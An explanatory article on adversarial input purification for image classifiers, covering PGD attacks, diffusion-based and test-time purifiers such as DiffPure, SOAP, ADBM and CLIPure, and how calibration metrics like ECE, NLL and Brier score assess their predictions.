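# Input purification against adversarial attacks: online and offline methods and the calibration of their predictions

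## What does it mean to purify an input before prediction?

Input purification is a defence for machine-learning models against adversarial attacks, in which an attacker alters an input, such as a photograph, so that a model predicts wrongly. A purifier estimates the original input from the one it receives, and the model predicts from that estimate. This happens at prediction time, after training; attacks that corrupt the training data are a different problem. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, but the same approach can be applied to regression models, which predict a number rather than a class.

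### Perturbations, budgets and attackers

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that an attacker chooses in order to make a model predict wrongly. In the standard example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy altered a photograph given to GoogLeNet, a neural network that classifies images. They shifted every pixel value up or down by 0.007, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet rescales it. Nobody would notice the difference by eye, but GoogLeNet classified the altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon (*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019).

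The attacker gets this effect by choosing the direction of each pixel's change to suit the model. In the method of Goodfellow and colleagues, the perturbation is ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), where J is the training loss, θ the model's parameters, x the image, y its label and ε the size of the change. These small changes add up. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, changing each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign moves the output by εmn. For a digit image of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, with weights of average magnitude 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the output moves by about 3.9, although no pixel changes by more than a tenth of its range. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out.

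The change must be limited, since otherwise an attacker could replace the panda with a picture of a gibbon. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the limit as a set S of allowed perturbations, usually all those below some size ε, called the budget. Two common measures of size are the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel, and the ℓ2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of squared changes. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unifying Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*, tabulate their results at an ℓ2 budget of 2.0. On a 784-pixel image with values between 0 and 1, an attacker could use that budget to turn four pixels from black to white or to change every pixel by 0.07. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.25 on the same image allows an ℓ2 norm of up to 7, so readers need to know which norm is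 used to interpret ε.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the usual way to search for a damaging perturbation inside the budget. It repeats one step:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)) )

Here L is the model's loss, α is the step size, and Π is the projection that brings the image back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside. Each step raises the loss a little. For an ℓ2 budget, Arce and colleagues divide the gradient by its length instead of taking its sign. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, and PGD has been a standard benchmark since.

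*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats the attacker's goals, knowledge and budget (how much the attacker may change the input) as parts of the threat model that every defence needs before it can be tested. When a purifier π is placed before a classifier f, the right attack depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker who sees only the classifier runs PGD on the loss of f(x), relying on the perturbation to survive purification. An attacker who sees the whole pipeline mounts an adaptive attack, running PGD on the loss of f(π(x)) to search directly for inputs that still produce an error after purification.

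The term "white-box" does not always specify whether the attacker in an experiment had access to the defence as well as the model. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) defines it as complete access to the model and its defences, whereas Arce and colleagues define it as complete knowledge of the model. Robust accuracy, the share of correct predictions on attacked inputs, is hard to interpret without that detail.

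### The pipeline and its appeal

Written out, the sequence is:

clean input x → attacker → observed input x′ → purifier → estimate x̂ → model → prediction

Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021) demonstrate purification on handwritten digits in *Online Adversarial Purification Based on Self-Supervised Learning*. An attacker perturbs an image of an 8 so that the network classifies it as a 3, and after purification the network classifies it as an 8 again.

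Purification has no exact solution because several different clean images could have led to the same x′. Even a weaker goal, finding any x̂ that is close to x′ and correctly classified, can't be checked without the true label and the attacker's budget, and the defender has neither. Every purifier therefore needs a stand-in for the missing information. This may be a generative model of clean data, as in DiffPure, which adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model. It may also be an auxiliary task on which attacked images score poorly, as in SOAP, the method of Shi and colleagues.

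The defender does not know whether an input has been attacked, so the purifier normally processes every input, including the clean ones. It must change each input enough to remove any perturbation without removing details that the classifier needs. Evaluations therefore report both robust accuracy and clean accuracy, the share of correct predictions on unattacked inputs.

Purification is attractive because it can leave the classifier unchanged. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), who introduced DiffPure in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, stress that a defender can train a generative purifier without reference to the classifier or to any type of attack, and then put it in front of an existing system. This holds for many purifiers, but it is not part of the definition. SOAP requires the classifier to learn an auxiliary task during training, so a defender cannot add it to a network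 that is already trained. The purifiers of Arce and colleagues start from an adversarial channel, a probability model of how a clean input becomes the observed one, and any such model includes an assumption about the attacker.

The main alternative is adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked examples so that it predicts correctly without a purifier. Mądry and colleagues formulate this as finding the parameters θ that minimise the average, over the data, of the largest loss that any perturbation in S can cause. In practice, PGD generates the perturbations and ordinary training adjusts θ to reduce the loss on them. If training succeeds, the model is robust to every perturbation in S, however the attacker finds it, but has no guarantee outside S. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) lists poor transfer to unseen attacks and the need to retrain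 for each new threat among the main weaknesses of adversarial training.

### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Goodfellow and colleagues also tried a simpler form of adversarial training on digit images. It reduced their network's error rate on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the network's average confidence on the remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. Robust accuracy counts mistakes but doesn't measure the model's confidence in them, so anyone who acts on the probabilities, for example by sending doubtful cases to a person, needs other metrics as well.

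A model's predictive distribution gives the probability of each possible outcome for an input, or a probability density if the outcome is a number. The model is well calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the images to which it assigns a class with 80% confidence should belong to that class.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures this directly. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

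ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ / N) · |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

with nᵢ the number of predictions in bin i and N the total. Negative log-likelihood (NLL, also called log-loss) works differently. For each prediction it takes minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true outcome, and then averages. The Brier score adds up, over all the classes, the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened (1 for the true class, 0 for the rest). For all three, lower is better.

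An example shows the differences. Three predictors classify the same 100 images, spread evenly over ten classes. The first gives every class a probability of 0.1. The second gives one class 0.99 and another 0.01; its first choice is correct for 90 images, and its second choice is correct for the other 10. The third is the same except on those 10 images, where it gives the 0.01 to another wrong class and only 10⁻¹² to the true class.

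| Predictor | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 10% | 0 | 0.90 | 2.30 |
| Right 90 times, truth given 0.01 on errors | 90% | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Right 90 times, truth given 10⁻¹² on errors | 90% | 0.09 | 0.20 | 2.77 |

The uniform guess has an NLL of ln 10 ≈ 2.30. The third predictor is right nine times out of ten but has a higher NLL, because each of its ten errors carries a penalty of about 27.6. This penalty grows without limit as the probability given to the truth approaches zero. With ten errors in a hundred, a model of this kind has a higher NLL than the uniform guess once it gives the truth a probability below roughly one in ten billion. With twenty errors, that threshold rises to one in a hundred thousand. ECE and the Brier score barely change from the second predictor to the third, because ECE uses only the confidence in the chosen class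 and the Brier score of a single prediction cannot exceed 2.

The uniform guess is also perfectly calibrated, because its confidence is 10% and it is right 10% of the time. It is still useless, so ECE is not enough on its own. A model that gives 0.99 confidence and is right for 99 images in a hundred, with the true class as its second choice on the last one, also has an ECE of zero, but its NLL is 0.06, compared with 2.30 for the uniform guess. This gap comes entirely from discrimination, the ability to tell the classes apart. NLL and the Brier score both combine discrimination with calibration, so when two defences differ in accuracy, a difference in NLL between them is only partly a difference in calibration. This caution applies to the comparison by Arce and colleagues, who use NLL as their measure of predictive uncertainty and calibration.

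There is still a case for NLL because, like the Brier score, it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probabilities. In *Clustered Calibration*, Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport (2025) prefer these two scores to ECE, because ECE depends on an arbitrary choice of bins and can hide errors that cancel within a bin. They have some stake in this, since they argue that ECE undervalues the kind of recalibration method they propose, but the objection about bins holds regardless.

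The benchmark of 2.30 does not apply to regression, because NLL then uses a density and its value depends on the units of the outcome. NLL still penalizes overconfidence. If a model predicts a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and its mean is off by 3 units, the error adds 3²/(2σ²) to the NLL. This term is 4.5 when σ is 1 and 450 when σ is 0.1.

Two more measures concern uncertainty that a system can act on before anyone knows the correct label. Predictive entropy, −Σ p · ln p over the classes, is zero when a model puts all its probability on one class and ln 10 when it spreads it evenly over ten. Selective accuracy is the accuracy on the inputs left after removing the most uncertain ones; Arce and colleagues remove the half with the highest entropy. It tests how the model ranks inputs by uncertainty, not the probabilities themselves, so a model that is overconfident on every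 input can still score well if its errors are among its less certain predictions.

### Two meanings of "online" and "offline"

In the engineering sense, a purifier is online if it solves an optimisation problem for each input as it arrives. SOAP (Self-supervised Online Adversarial Purification), for example, adjusts the image by gradient descent, much as a PGD attack does, while keeping the network's parameters fixed. An offline purifier, such as DiffPure, is trained beforehand and applies the same procedure to every input. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, call defences that optimise at test time "adaptive", a use of the word unrelated to its meaning in "adaptive attack".

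Arce and colleagues use "online" and "offline" in a Bayesian sense. Training gives them a collection of plausible parameter settings, or samples, instead of a single network, and they average the predictions of all of them. When x′ arrives, both of their purifiers calculate how probable each candidate clean input is. The online one, onPure, also reweights the parameter samples, giving more weight to those under which x′ was more probable. If there are two equally weighted samples and x′ is three times as probable under the first, onPure changes the weights of their predictions to 75% and 25%, while the offline one, offPure, keeps them at 50% each.

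| Family | Example | Computed for each new input | Model parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained purifier | DiffPure | A cleaned image, by a fixed procedure | Unchanged |
| Test-time optimisation | SOAP | A correction to the image, by gradient descent | Unchanged |
| Offline Bayesian | offPure | Probabilities of candidate clean inputs | Samples keep equal weights |
| Online Bayesian | onPure | Probabilities of candidate clean inputs | Samples receive new weights |

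SOAP is therefore online in the first sense but would not count as online in the second, while offPure, despite its name, does its inference when the input arrives. Arce and colleagues keep offPure partly as a diagnostic, because comparing it with onPure separates the effect of reweighting the parameters from the effect of purifying the input. A gap between offPure and onPure is not evidence about whether SOAP would give better probabilities than DiffPure, because neither SOAP nor DiffPure changes the parameters.

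## How does a purifier learned beforehand remove a perturbation?

The earliest learned purifiers were networks trained to filter out an attack as if it were noise. In 2014 Shixiang Gu and Luca Rigazio trained denoising autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, on pairs of attacked and clean digits. Training minimised the squared difference between the rebuilt image and the clean one. The autoencoders removed much of the perturbation, but an attacker who treated autoencoder and classifier as a single network could fool the pair with smaller changes than were needed to fool the classifier alone.

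MagNet (Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen, 2017) used an autoencoder trained only on clean images to minimise reconstruction error, so that it would move an unfamiliar input towards images it could reproduce. Separate detectors rejected inputs that lay too far from those images. Fangzhou Liao and colleagues (2018) returned to training on pairs of attacked and clean images, using a U-Net, a network whose early layers pass fine detail directly to its late ones. They noticed that the small errors left by pixel-by-pixel denoising grew as they passed through the classifier's layers, so they trained their denoiser to minimise the difference between the classifier's internal activations on the denoised and clean images.

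Purifiers still differ on whether their training includes attacked images and whether it involves the classifier. DiffPure's training involves neither.

### Adding noise and removing it

DiffPure relies on a diffusion model, a network that has learned to remove Gaussian noise from clean images at every noise level. Such a model normally generates new images, starting from pure noise. Nie and colleagues start from the image that arrives and add only part of the noise:

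x(t*) = √α(t*) · x′ + √(1 − α(t*)) · ε

Here ε contains an independent standard normal draw for each colour value of each pixel, and the defender chooses the time t* between 0 and 1. The factor α(t) equals exp(−∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds), where the noise rate β rises linearly with time. It is 1 at t = 0, which leaves the image unchanged, and so close to 0 at t = 1 that the result is almost entirely noise.

For CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, Nie and colleagues used a pretrained diffusion model that Yang Song and colleagues had published in 2021. In its standard settings, β rises from 0.1 to 20 and colour values run from −1 to 1. Against ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255, they chose t* = 0.1. The integral of β from 0 to t* is then 0.1 × 0.1 + ½ × 19.9 × 0.1² = 0.1095, so α is 0.896. Diffusion up to t* therefore multiplies each colour value by 0.947 and adds noise with a standard deviation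 of 0.322.

To compare with the noise, a perturbation of 8/255 on a range from 0 to 1 must be converted to 0.063 on a range from −1 to 1. It shrinks to 0.059 when DiffPure scales the image down. The noise in any single colour value is therefore about 5.4 times as large as the perturbation. On a scale of 256 brightness levels, the attacker changes each value by up to 8 levels, and DiffPure adds noise of about 43 levels.

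The noise hides the attack in any single pixel, but not across the whole image. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and the attacker shifts them all in a coordinated pattern. Measured along that pattern, the total shift is 0.059 × √3072 ≈ 3.3, while the noise in the same direction has a standard deviation of only 0.32. The shift is about ten times that standard deviation, so anyone who knew the pattern could still find it.

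Nie and colleagues prove a weaker result, that noise brings the clean and attacked distributions closer together. They measure the distance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. If pₜ is the distribution of clean images after noising up to time t, and qₜ the same for attacked images, then

d KL(pₜ ‖ qₜ) / dt = −½ β(t) · E ‖∇ log pₜ − ∇ log qₜ‖²

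with the average taken over pₜ. The right-hand side is never positive, so the divergence can only fall. The theorem does not give its size at the moment when DiffPure stops adding noise. For one image and a copy with every value shifted by the full 8/255, the divergence between the two noised versions at t* = 0.1 is still about 52. The theorem also holds for any two distributions, such as photographs of cats and photographs of dogs. Noise blurs the difference between classes as surely as it blurs the attack, and purification depends on the attack being the smaller and more local of the two.

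The second step is to run the diffusion model backwards from t* to 0. Nie and colleagues move in steps of Δt = 0.001, and each step updates the image as follows:

x ← x + ½ β(t) · [x + 2 s(x, t)] · Δt + √(β(t) Δt) · z

The network's output s(x, t) estimates the gradient of log pₜ, the direction that makes x more probable as a noisy version of a clean image. The last term adds a little fresh noise z. With t* = 0.1, the purifier repeats this step 100 times. The network has learned only the edges, textures and shapes of clean images, so it tends to replace whatever the noise has obscured with these features, which removes most of the attacker's pattern.

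Pixel by pixel, a purified image is usually no closer to the original photograph than the attacked image was. In *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation*, Lei, Yam and colleagues (2024) compared 1,000 photographs with their attacked and purified versions. Their signal-to-noise figures convert to a root-mean-square difference from the originals of about 5 brightness levels for the attacked images and about 16 for DiffPure's outputs, with t* at 0.25. DiffPure can still restore the correct prediction, despite introducing roughly three times as much distortion as the attacker, because its distortion isn't chosen to mislead the classifier.

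Both steps draw random numbers, so the same input gives a slightly different output each time. Nie and colleagues tested how much this matters by running a deterministic version of the reverse process on CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was similar (90.8% with the deterministic version and 89.0% with the random one), but robust accuracy fell from 70.6% to 39.9%. In *ADBM*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison with a stronger adaptive attack and measured robust accuracy of 45.8% with a random sampler and 41.2% with a deterministic one. Randomness seems to have contributed little to the purification itself, and much of the earlier gap probably arose because the weaker attack was less effective against a random process.

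### How much noise is enough?

A diffusion purifier must add enough noise to remove the attack without erasing the features that identify the image's class. Lei and colleagues measured this tradeoff with their own faster diffusion purifier on 500 images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The attacks had a budget of 8/255 and targeted only the classifier, a standard ResNet-50 network.

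| Noise level t* | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on attacked images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 81.2% | 43.4% |
| 0.06 | 81.4% | 56.0% |
| 0.10 | 81.2% | 59.4% |
| 0.20 | 79.2% | 66.4% |
| 0.25 | 76.6% | 68.4% |

Extra noise up to 0.10 does not lower accuracy on clean images. Raising the noise from 0.20 to 0.25 lowers accuracy on clean images by 2.6 points and raises it on attacked images by only 2, so a defender who expects few attacks would add less noise than one who expects many.

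When Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure, clean accuracy fell steadily as t* grew, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. Li and colleagues used a stronger attack and found that robust accuracy kept rising with the amount of noise. The best setting therefore depends on both the size of the perturbation and how well the attacker searches for it.

DiffPure's training doesn't depend on the attack, but someone still has to choose t* to suit it. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues used 0.1 against ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255, 0.075 against ℓ2 attacks of 0.5, and 0.125 when one setting had to cover several kinds of attack. On ImageNet they used 0.15. For high-resolution portraits, where the classifier only had to decide whether a person was wearing glasses, they used 0.5 and still kept 93.8% clean accuracy, because glasses on a large portrait remain visible under noise that would obscure a bird in a small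 photograph.

Purification lowers accuracy most when classes differ only in fine details. Chen and Lu (2025), in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, ran DiffPure on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size but a hundred classes instead of ten. Clean accuracy fell from 94.8% to about 88% on CIFAR-10 and from 81.7% to 62.0% on CIFAR-100.

Nie and colleagues also offer a bound on the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean image x. With probability at least 1 − p,

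‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^{2γ} − 1) · C + γ · Cₛ

where δ is the perturbation, γ is half the integral of β up to t*, C depends on the number of colour values and on p, and Cₛ limits the size of the network's output. The last two terms grow with t*, which expresses the cost of noise. The benefit does not appear at all, since the bound is lowest at t* = 0, where the purifier does nothing. In the CIFAR-10 example, with p = 0.05, the middle term alone is about 27, compared with a perturbation of length 3.5. The bound gives a reason to keep t* small, but defenders have to find the right value by experiment.

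DiffPure also spreads its noise evenly over coarse and fine detail. MANI-Pure, a 2025 method, instead adapts the noise to the image's frequency spectrum. MANI-Pure found that perturbations concentrate in high-frequency components, which carry fine detail. It therefore adds more noise to the weak high-frequency components and less to the low frequencies, which carry the overall shape.

### When the purifier and the classifier have learned different images

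A purifier may also move images away from the kind the classifier was trained on, which Chen and Lu attribute to a difference in how the two models are trained. Developers usually train a classifier on images that have been recoloured, rotated or blended together, so that it can handle variety. They avoid such alterations when training a diffusion model, because it would then generate unnatural pictures. A classifier may therefore recognise an oddly tinted photograph of a cat that the diffusion model treats as improbable. The purifier then pulls the photograph towards its own training data, which may make it harder for the classifier to recognise. The same shift could distort the classifier's confidence even when its top prediction stays correct.

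Ordinary clean accuracy can miss this problem because the test images come from the same source as the training images. Chen and Lu built a data set that differs from the source only in colour, by applying the colour style of each of 20 ImageNet test pictures to the ImageNet images. They tested DiffPure, two later diffusion purifiers called ScoreOpt and MimicDiffusion, and their own non-diffusion purifier, MAEP, on the recoloured images. Recolouring reduced accuracy about twice as much with the diffusion purifiers as with MAEP.

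MAEP descends from the early denoisers. During training it receives an attacked image with half of its patches hidden, and it learns to rebuild the whole clean image by minimising the absolute difference in pixel values. At prediction time no patches are hidden. MAEP also changes images far less than DiffPure does. On unattacked ImageNet photographs, Chen and Lu's signal-to-noise figures correspond to a change of about 5 brightness levels for MAEP and 14 for DiffPure. The colour result may therefore have a simpler explanation, since a purifier that alters everything less will also alter unusual colours less, whether or not its training data match the classifier's.

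A second experiment fits the mismatch explanation less well. Chen and Lu used DiffPure with a model trained on CIFAR-100 to purify images for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Pulling images towards the wrong data should have lowered clean accuracy, but it rose from 89.6% with the matching purifier to 94.5%, almost the level of the classifier alone. Accuracy on attacked images fell from 89.5% to 69.0%. The reverse swap showed the same pattern. The mismatched purifier seems more likely to have done too little than to have moved images in the wrong direction. The colour experiment is better evidence for a mismatch, though it involves only one kind of shift and a competing method from the same researchers.

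Chen and Lu also test MAEP only against attackers who do not know about the purifier, so its good results on attacked images provide little evidence about the weakness that Gu and Rigazio found in 2014.

### Training for the task, and fewer steps

DiffPure's network has only learned to recover clean images from noised clean images, but at prediction time it may receive noised attacked images, which still differ from noised clean ones. For their Adversarial Diffusion Bridge Model (ADBM), Li and colleagues retrain the network to recover clean images from noised attacked ones.

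In ordinary diffusion training, the network learns to predict the noise ε from the input √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε. ADBM adds a multiple of the perturbation δ to this input. The multiple is √α at the noisiest point, as it would be for a real attacked image, and shrinks to zero as the process reaches the clean image. The network learns to predict the noise plus a corresponding multiple of δ, so removing its prediction removes both.

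Li and colleagues retrain an existing diffusion model for 30,000 steps, about a tenth of its original training. The perturbations come from a three-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255, which searches for changes that make the classifier wrong after purification while the classifier's parameters stay fixed.

In Li and colleagues' 2024 tests on CIFAR-10, ADBM averaged 53.5% robust accuracy over three types of attack, compared with 49.1% for DiffPure, at almost the same clean accuracy. The gain extended to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, although training had used only ℓ∞ perturbations. When they made the training perturbations without the classifier, the average dropped to 50.1%, so most of the gain depended on targeting the classifier's mistakes. This makes ADBM less independent than DiffPure, since the defender needs labelled images and a classifier to attack. The loss may be small, because a purifier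 trained with one classifier worked about as well with two others.

Li and colleagues also prove that ADBM would recover the clean image exactly if its training loss fell to zero. The loss cannot reach zero in general, since purification has no exact solution. The comparison with DiffPure is still informative, because the bound that Nie and colleagues give for DiffPure can never fall below the size of the perturbation.

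Purification was also slow. On an NVIDIA V100 graphics processor, Nie and colleagues' method took 10.6 seconds to purify and classify one CIFAR-10 image with t* = 0.1, and 17.1 seconds for an ImageNet image with t* = 0.15. The classifiers alone took about 0.06 seconds. The time grows in proportion to t*, because more noise takes more steps to remove.

Larger steps help only with the right sampler (the rule that turns the network's outputs into the next image). When Li and colleagues cut DiffPure's usual sampler from 100 steps to five, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 90.5% to 68.8%, and with one step it fell to 17.6%. With DDIM, a sampler that adds no fresh noise during sampling, it fell only from 93.5% to 92.4% with five steps and 91.8% with one. Robust accuracy stayed between 41% and 42% throughout. Most of DiffPure's running time was therefore avoidable without retraining the network.

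Lei and colleagues trained a network specifically to purify an image in a single step. They began with a consistency model, which learns to map every point on a denoising path directly to its clean end. Their version works on a compressed code of the image, and they add adversarial perturbations to the Gaussian noise during training. A large single step can lose the shapes in an image, so they also give the network a line drawing of the input, made by a conventional edge detector. By their measurements in 2024, the method took about 0.1 seconds per ImageNet image regardless of the noise level, compared with about 11 seconds for DiffPure.

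It is easier to credit the design for the speed than for the accuracy, because the accuracy gains are small. On 500 images, the edge drawing raised clean accuracy from 75.0% to 77.0%, a gain of ten images. Adding adversarial training to the drawing raised accuracy on attacked images from 73.2% to 75.0%, a gain of nine images.

Clean accuracy in the different tests is only comparable along each row of the following table, because the classifiers and settings differ.

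| Test | No purifier | DiffPure | Alternative purifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 97.0% | 92.5% | 91.9% (ADBM) |
| Lei and colleagues, ImageNet | 80.6% | 75.8% | 77.6% (single step) |
| Chen and Lu, CIFAR-10 | 94.8% | 88.2% | 92.3% (MAEP) |
| Chen and Lu, CIFAR-100 | 81.7% | 62.0% | 73.7% (MAEP) |

### Purifying the embedding instead of the picture

*CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025) purifies an image's embedding instead of restoring the image itself. The embedding is a vector produced by CLIP, a model that turns both images and texts into vectors and places an image close to a text that describes it. CLIP can classify a photograph without further training by comparing its embedding with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and choosing the nearest. An attack has to move the image's embedding to change the answer, which is why *CLIPure* works on the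 embedding.

CLIPure has two versions, which use different scores for how much an image's embedding resembles that of a clean image. CLIPure-Diff uses a diffusion model of CLIP embeddings from the image generator DALL-E 2. CLIPure-Cos uses no generative model and measures the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and that of the unfinished phrase "a photo of a." Both versions adjust the embedding to raise its score, keeping its length fixed because CLIP compares only directions.

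To support the choice of space, Zhang and colleagues attacked 512 ImageNet images and compared the scores of the clean and attacked versions. The two were far easier to separate in CLIP's embedding space than in pixel space, with a KL divergence several orders of magnitude larger. This is partly because the attacks targeted CLIP and had to displace its embeddings to succeed. Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument, but they show only that a larger divergence reduces a lower bound on the risk of purification errors, so the actual risk could still be high.

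Zhang and colleagues report that CLIPure reached 91.1% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 72.6% on ImageNet against AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, compared with 71.7% and 59.6% for the best earlier defences. Some of the difference may come from CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-text pairs, rather than from the purifier. Zhang and colleagues also report that CLIPure-Cos is two to three orders of magnitude more efficient than earlier purification because it does not run a generative model.

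All of CLIPure's networks are trained beforehand, but it is partly a form of test-time optimisation because it searches for a better-scoring embedding for each image.

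## How does a purifier fitted to each input work?

A purifier that uses test-time optimisation searches for a small correction to each image it receives. Ideally, the search would lower the classification loss for the true label, which amounts to running PGD in reverse. In *Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost*, Yeh, Yu and Lu (2025) show how well this would work if the defender knew the labels. They moved each CIFAR-10 training image a few steps in the direction that lowered an ordinary classifier's loss, and then attacked it. Accuracy under attack was 0.2% without these steps, 83.6% with three and 96.8% with five.

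A real defender receives the image only after the attack, and without its label. Yeh and colleagues also trained a purifier to imitate these moves without the label. Imitating one step raised accuracy on attacked test images from 73.1% to 86.1%, but imitating seven lowered it to 56.2%. They suggest that further steps stopped helping because the purifier lacked the label.

Test-time optimisation therefore uses a substitute loss, L_sub, that needs no label, and looks for the correction r that solves

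minimise L_sub(x′ + r), subject to ‖r‖ ≤ b

where x′ is the observed image and b is the budget for the correction. The methods differ mainly in what they use as L_sub, and some replace the limit on r with a different constraint.

### SOAP

SOAP takes its substitute loss from self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from tasks whose answers come from the data themselves. Shi and colleagues train an encoder that turns an image into features, which go to both a classifier and an auxiliary part that performs the self-supervised task. Training minimises L_cls + λ · L_aux, where L_cls is the classification loss, L_aux the auxiliary loss, and λ sets the balance between them. The idea is that a perturbation that distorts the features enough to mislead the classifier should also make the auxiliary task harder.

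At prediction time, SOAP starts with r = 0 and repeats the following step:

r ← r − η · sign(∇L_aux(x′ + r))

After each step, SOAP clips each component of r to between −b and b and keeps the pixels within their valid range. This is PGD with a minus sign and a different loss. One equation in the paper has a plus sign, which would raise the loss, but the algorithm has the minus. On CIFAR-10, SOAP takes five steps with η = 4/255. Shi and colleagues found that a few large steps worked better than many small ones, which could get stuck in a local minimum close to the attacked image. Large steps leave some noise, but the network can tolerate it because its training images also contained random noise.

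A suitable auxiliary task must be sensitive to attacks, quick to compute and differentiable with respect to every pixel. Shi and colleagues tried three:

- **Reconstruction.** A decoder rebuilds the image from its features, and the loss is the squared difference between the two. SOAP uses only the gradient of this loss and never passes the rebuilt image to the classifier. Shi and colleagues used this task for handwritten digits, because simple autoencoders reconstruct realistic photographs poorly.
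- **Rotation.** The network receives four copies of the image, turned by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and predicts the angle of each. This suits photographs but not digits, since a 0 or an 8 looks the same upside down and a 6 becomes a 9. Training uses the usual cross-entropy loss. Purification uses squared error instead, because cross-entropy led SOAP to choose corrections that were too small.
- **Label consistency.** The classifier processes two versions of the image, and the loss is the squared distance between its two sets of class scores. At prediction time, one version is the image itself and the other is a flipped and cropped copy. This task requires no extra network.

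The budget b is harder to set because the defender doesn't know the size of the attack. SOAP runs the loop with a range of budgets and, for each image, keeps the smallest one that gives the lowest auxiliary loss. Shi and colleagues plotted the average loss against the budget and found that the curve flattened slightly above the attacker's true budget. A small overestimate improved accuracy.

These were the original results on CIFAR-10, with PGD attacks of 8/255:

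| Defence | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, attacked | Wide-ResNet-28, clean | Wide-ResNet-28, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 0.0% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 74.2% | 42.1% | 85.9% | 41.5% |
| SOAP, rotation | 72.0% | 38.5% | 90.9% | 51.9% |
| SOAP, label consistency | 84.1% | 51.4% | 91.9% | 53.6% |

With label consistency, SOAP appeared to beat adversarial training on both kinds of image, although it was trained without attacks. On digits, however, it did so with a small fully connected network (61.9% accuracy under PGD, compared with 57.1% for adversarial training) but not with a convolutional one (84.9%, compared with 93.2%).

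These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because the attacks in the table targeted the classifier without the purification loop. Shi and colleagues also tried an attack meant to be stronger, which raised the classification loss while keeping the auxiliary loss low, but found it no more effective. When Croce and colleagues designed an attack specifically for the purification loop, the accuracy of the smaller label-consistency network fell to 3.7%.

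### When does a lower substitute loss give the right class?

The substitute loss must rise under attack, or the purifier has nothing to correct. Its gradient must also lead back towards the right class. To a first approximation, one SOAP step changes the classification loss by

−η · ∇L_cls · sign(∇L_aux)

so the step helps only if this dot product is positive. Joint training makes both losses low on clean images, but it includes no term that aligns their gradients on attacked ones.

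SOAP met the first condition much better than the second. Purification reduced the average auxiliary loss on attacked images to roughly its level on clean images, but the classifier still got about half of the attacked CIFAR-10 images wrong. The auxiliary loss can be low even when the predicted class is wrong, because a network that mistakes a cat for a dog may still identify the image's orientation correctly and may make the same mistake on a flipped copy.

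Shi and colleagues calculated an upper limit for SOAP by using the true label to choose the best budget for each image. With rotation on the larger network, this raised accuracy under PGD only from 51.9% to 52.6%. No available budget would have fixed most of the remaining errors, so they came from the direction of the correction. With label consistency, accuracy rose from 53.6% to 63.1%. For about one image in ten, some budget gave the right class but the auxiliary loss selected a budget that did not. Part of that gain may be luck, because using the true label to choose among several predictions raises accuracy anyway.

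A 2022 defence by Alfarra and colleagues takes the classifier's own prediction as the label and adjusts the image to make the classifier more confident in it. The gradient therefore carries no information about the right class, and if the prediction is wrong, the adjustment reinforces the error. Croce and colleagues measured 66.6% accuracy both with and without this defence under an attack that used only the predicted labels.

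A low loss can guarantee the right class under stricter conditions, which Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Purification with the Manifold Hypothesis*, set out. Their substitute is based on the reconstruction error of an autoencoder whose compressed code also feeds the classifier. They assume an ideal classifier that gives each code the label that a person would give to the decoded picture. Suppose that a person would still recognise the clean image x after any change of size up to τ, and that the autoencoder reproduces x with an error κ smaller than τ. The argument then has three steps:

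1. If the perturbation and the correction are each no larger than (τ − κ)/2, the purified image lies within τ − κ of x.
2. If the purified image has a reconstruction error of at most κ, its decoded version lies within τ of x.
3. A person would therefore still recognise the decoded version, and the ideal classifier gives the same answer.

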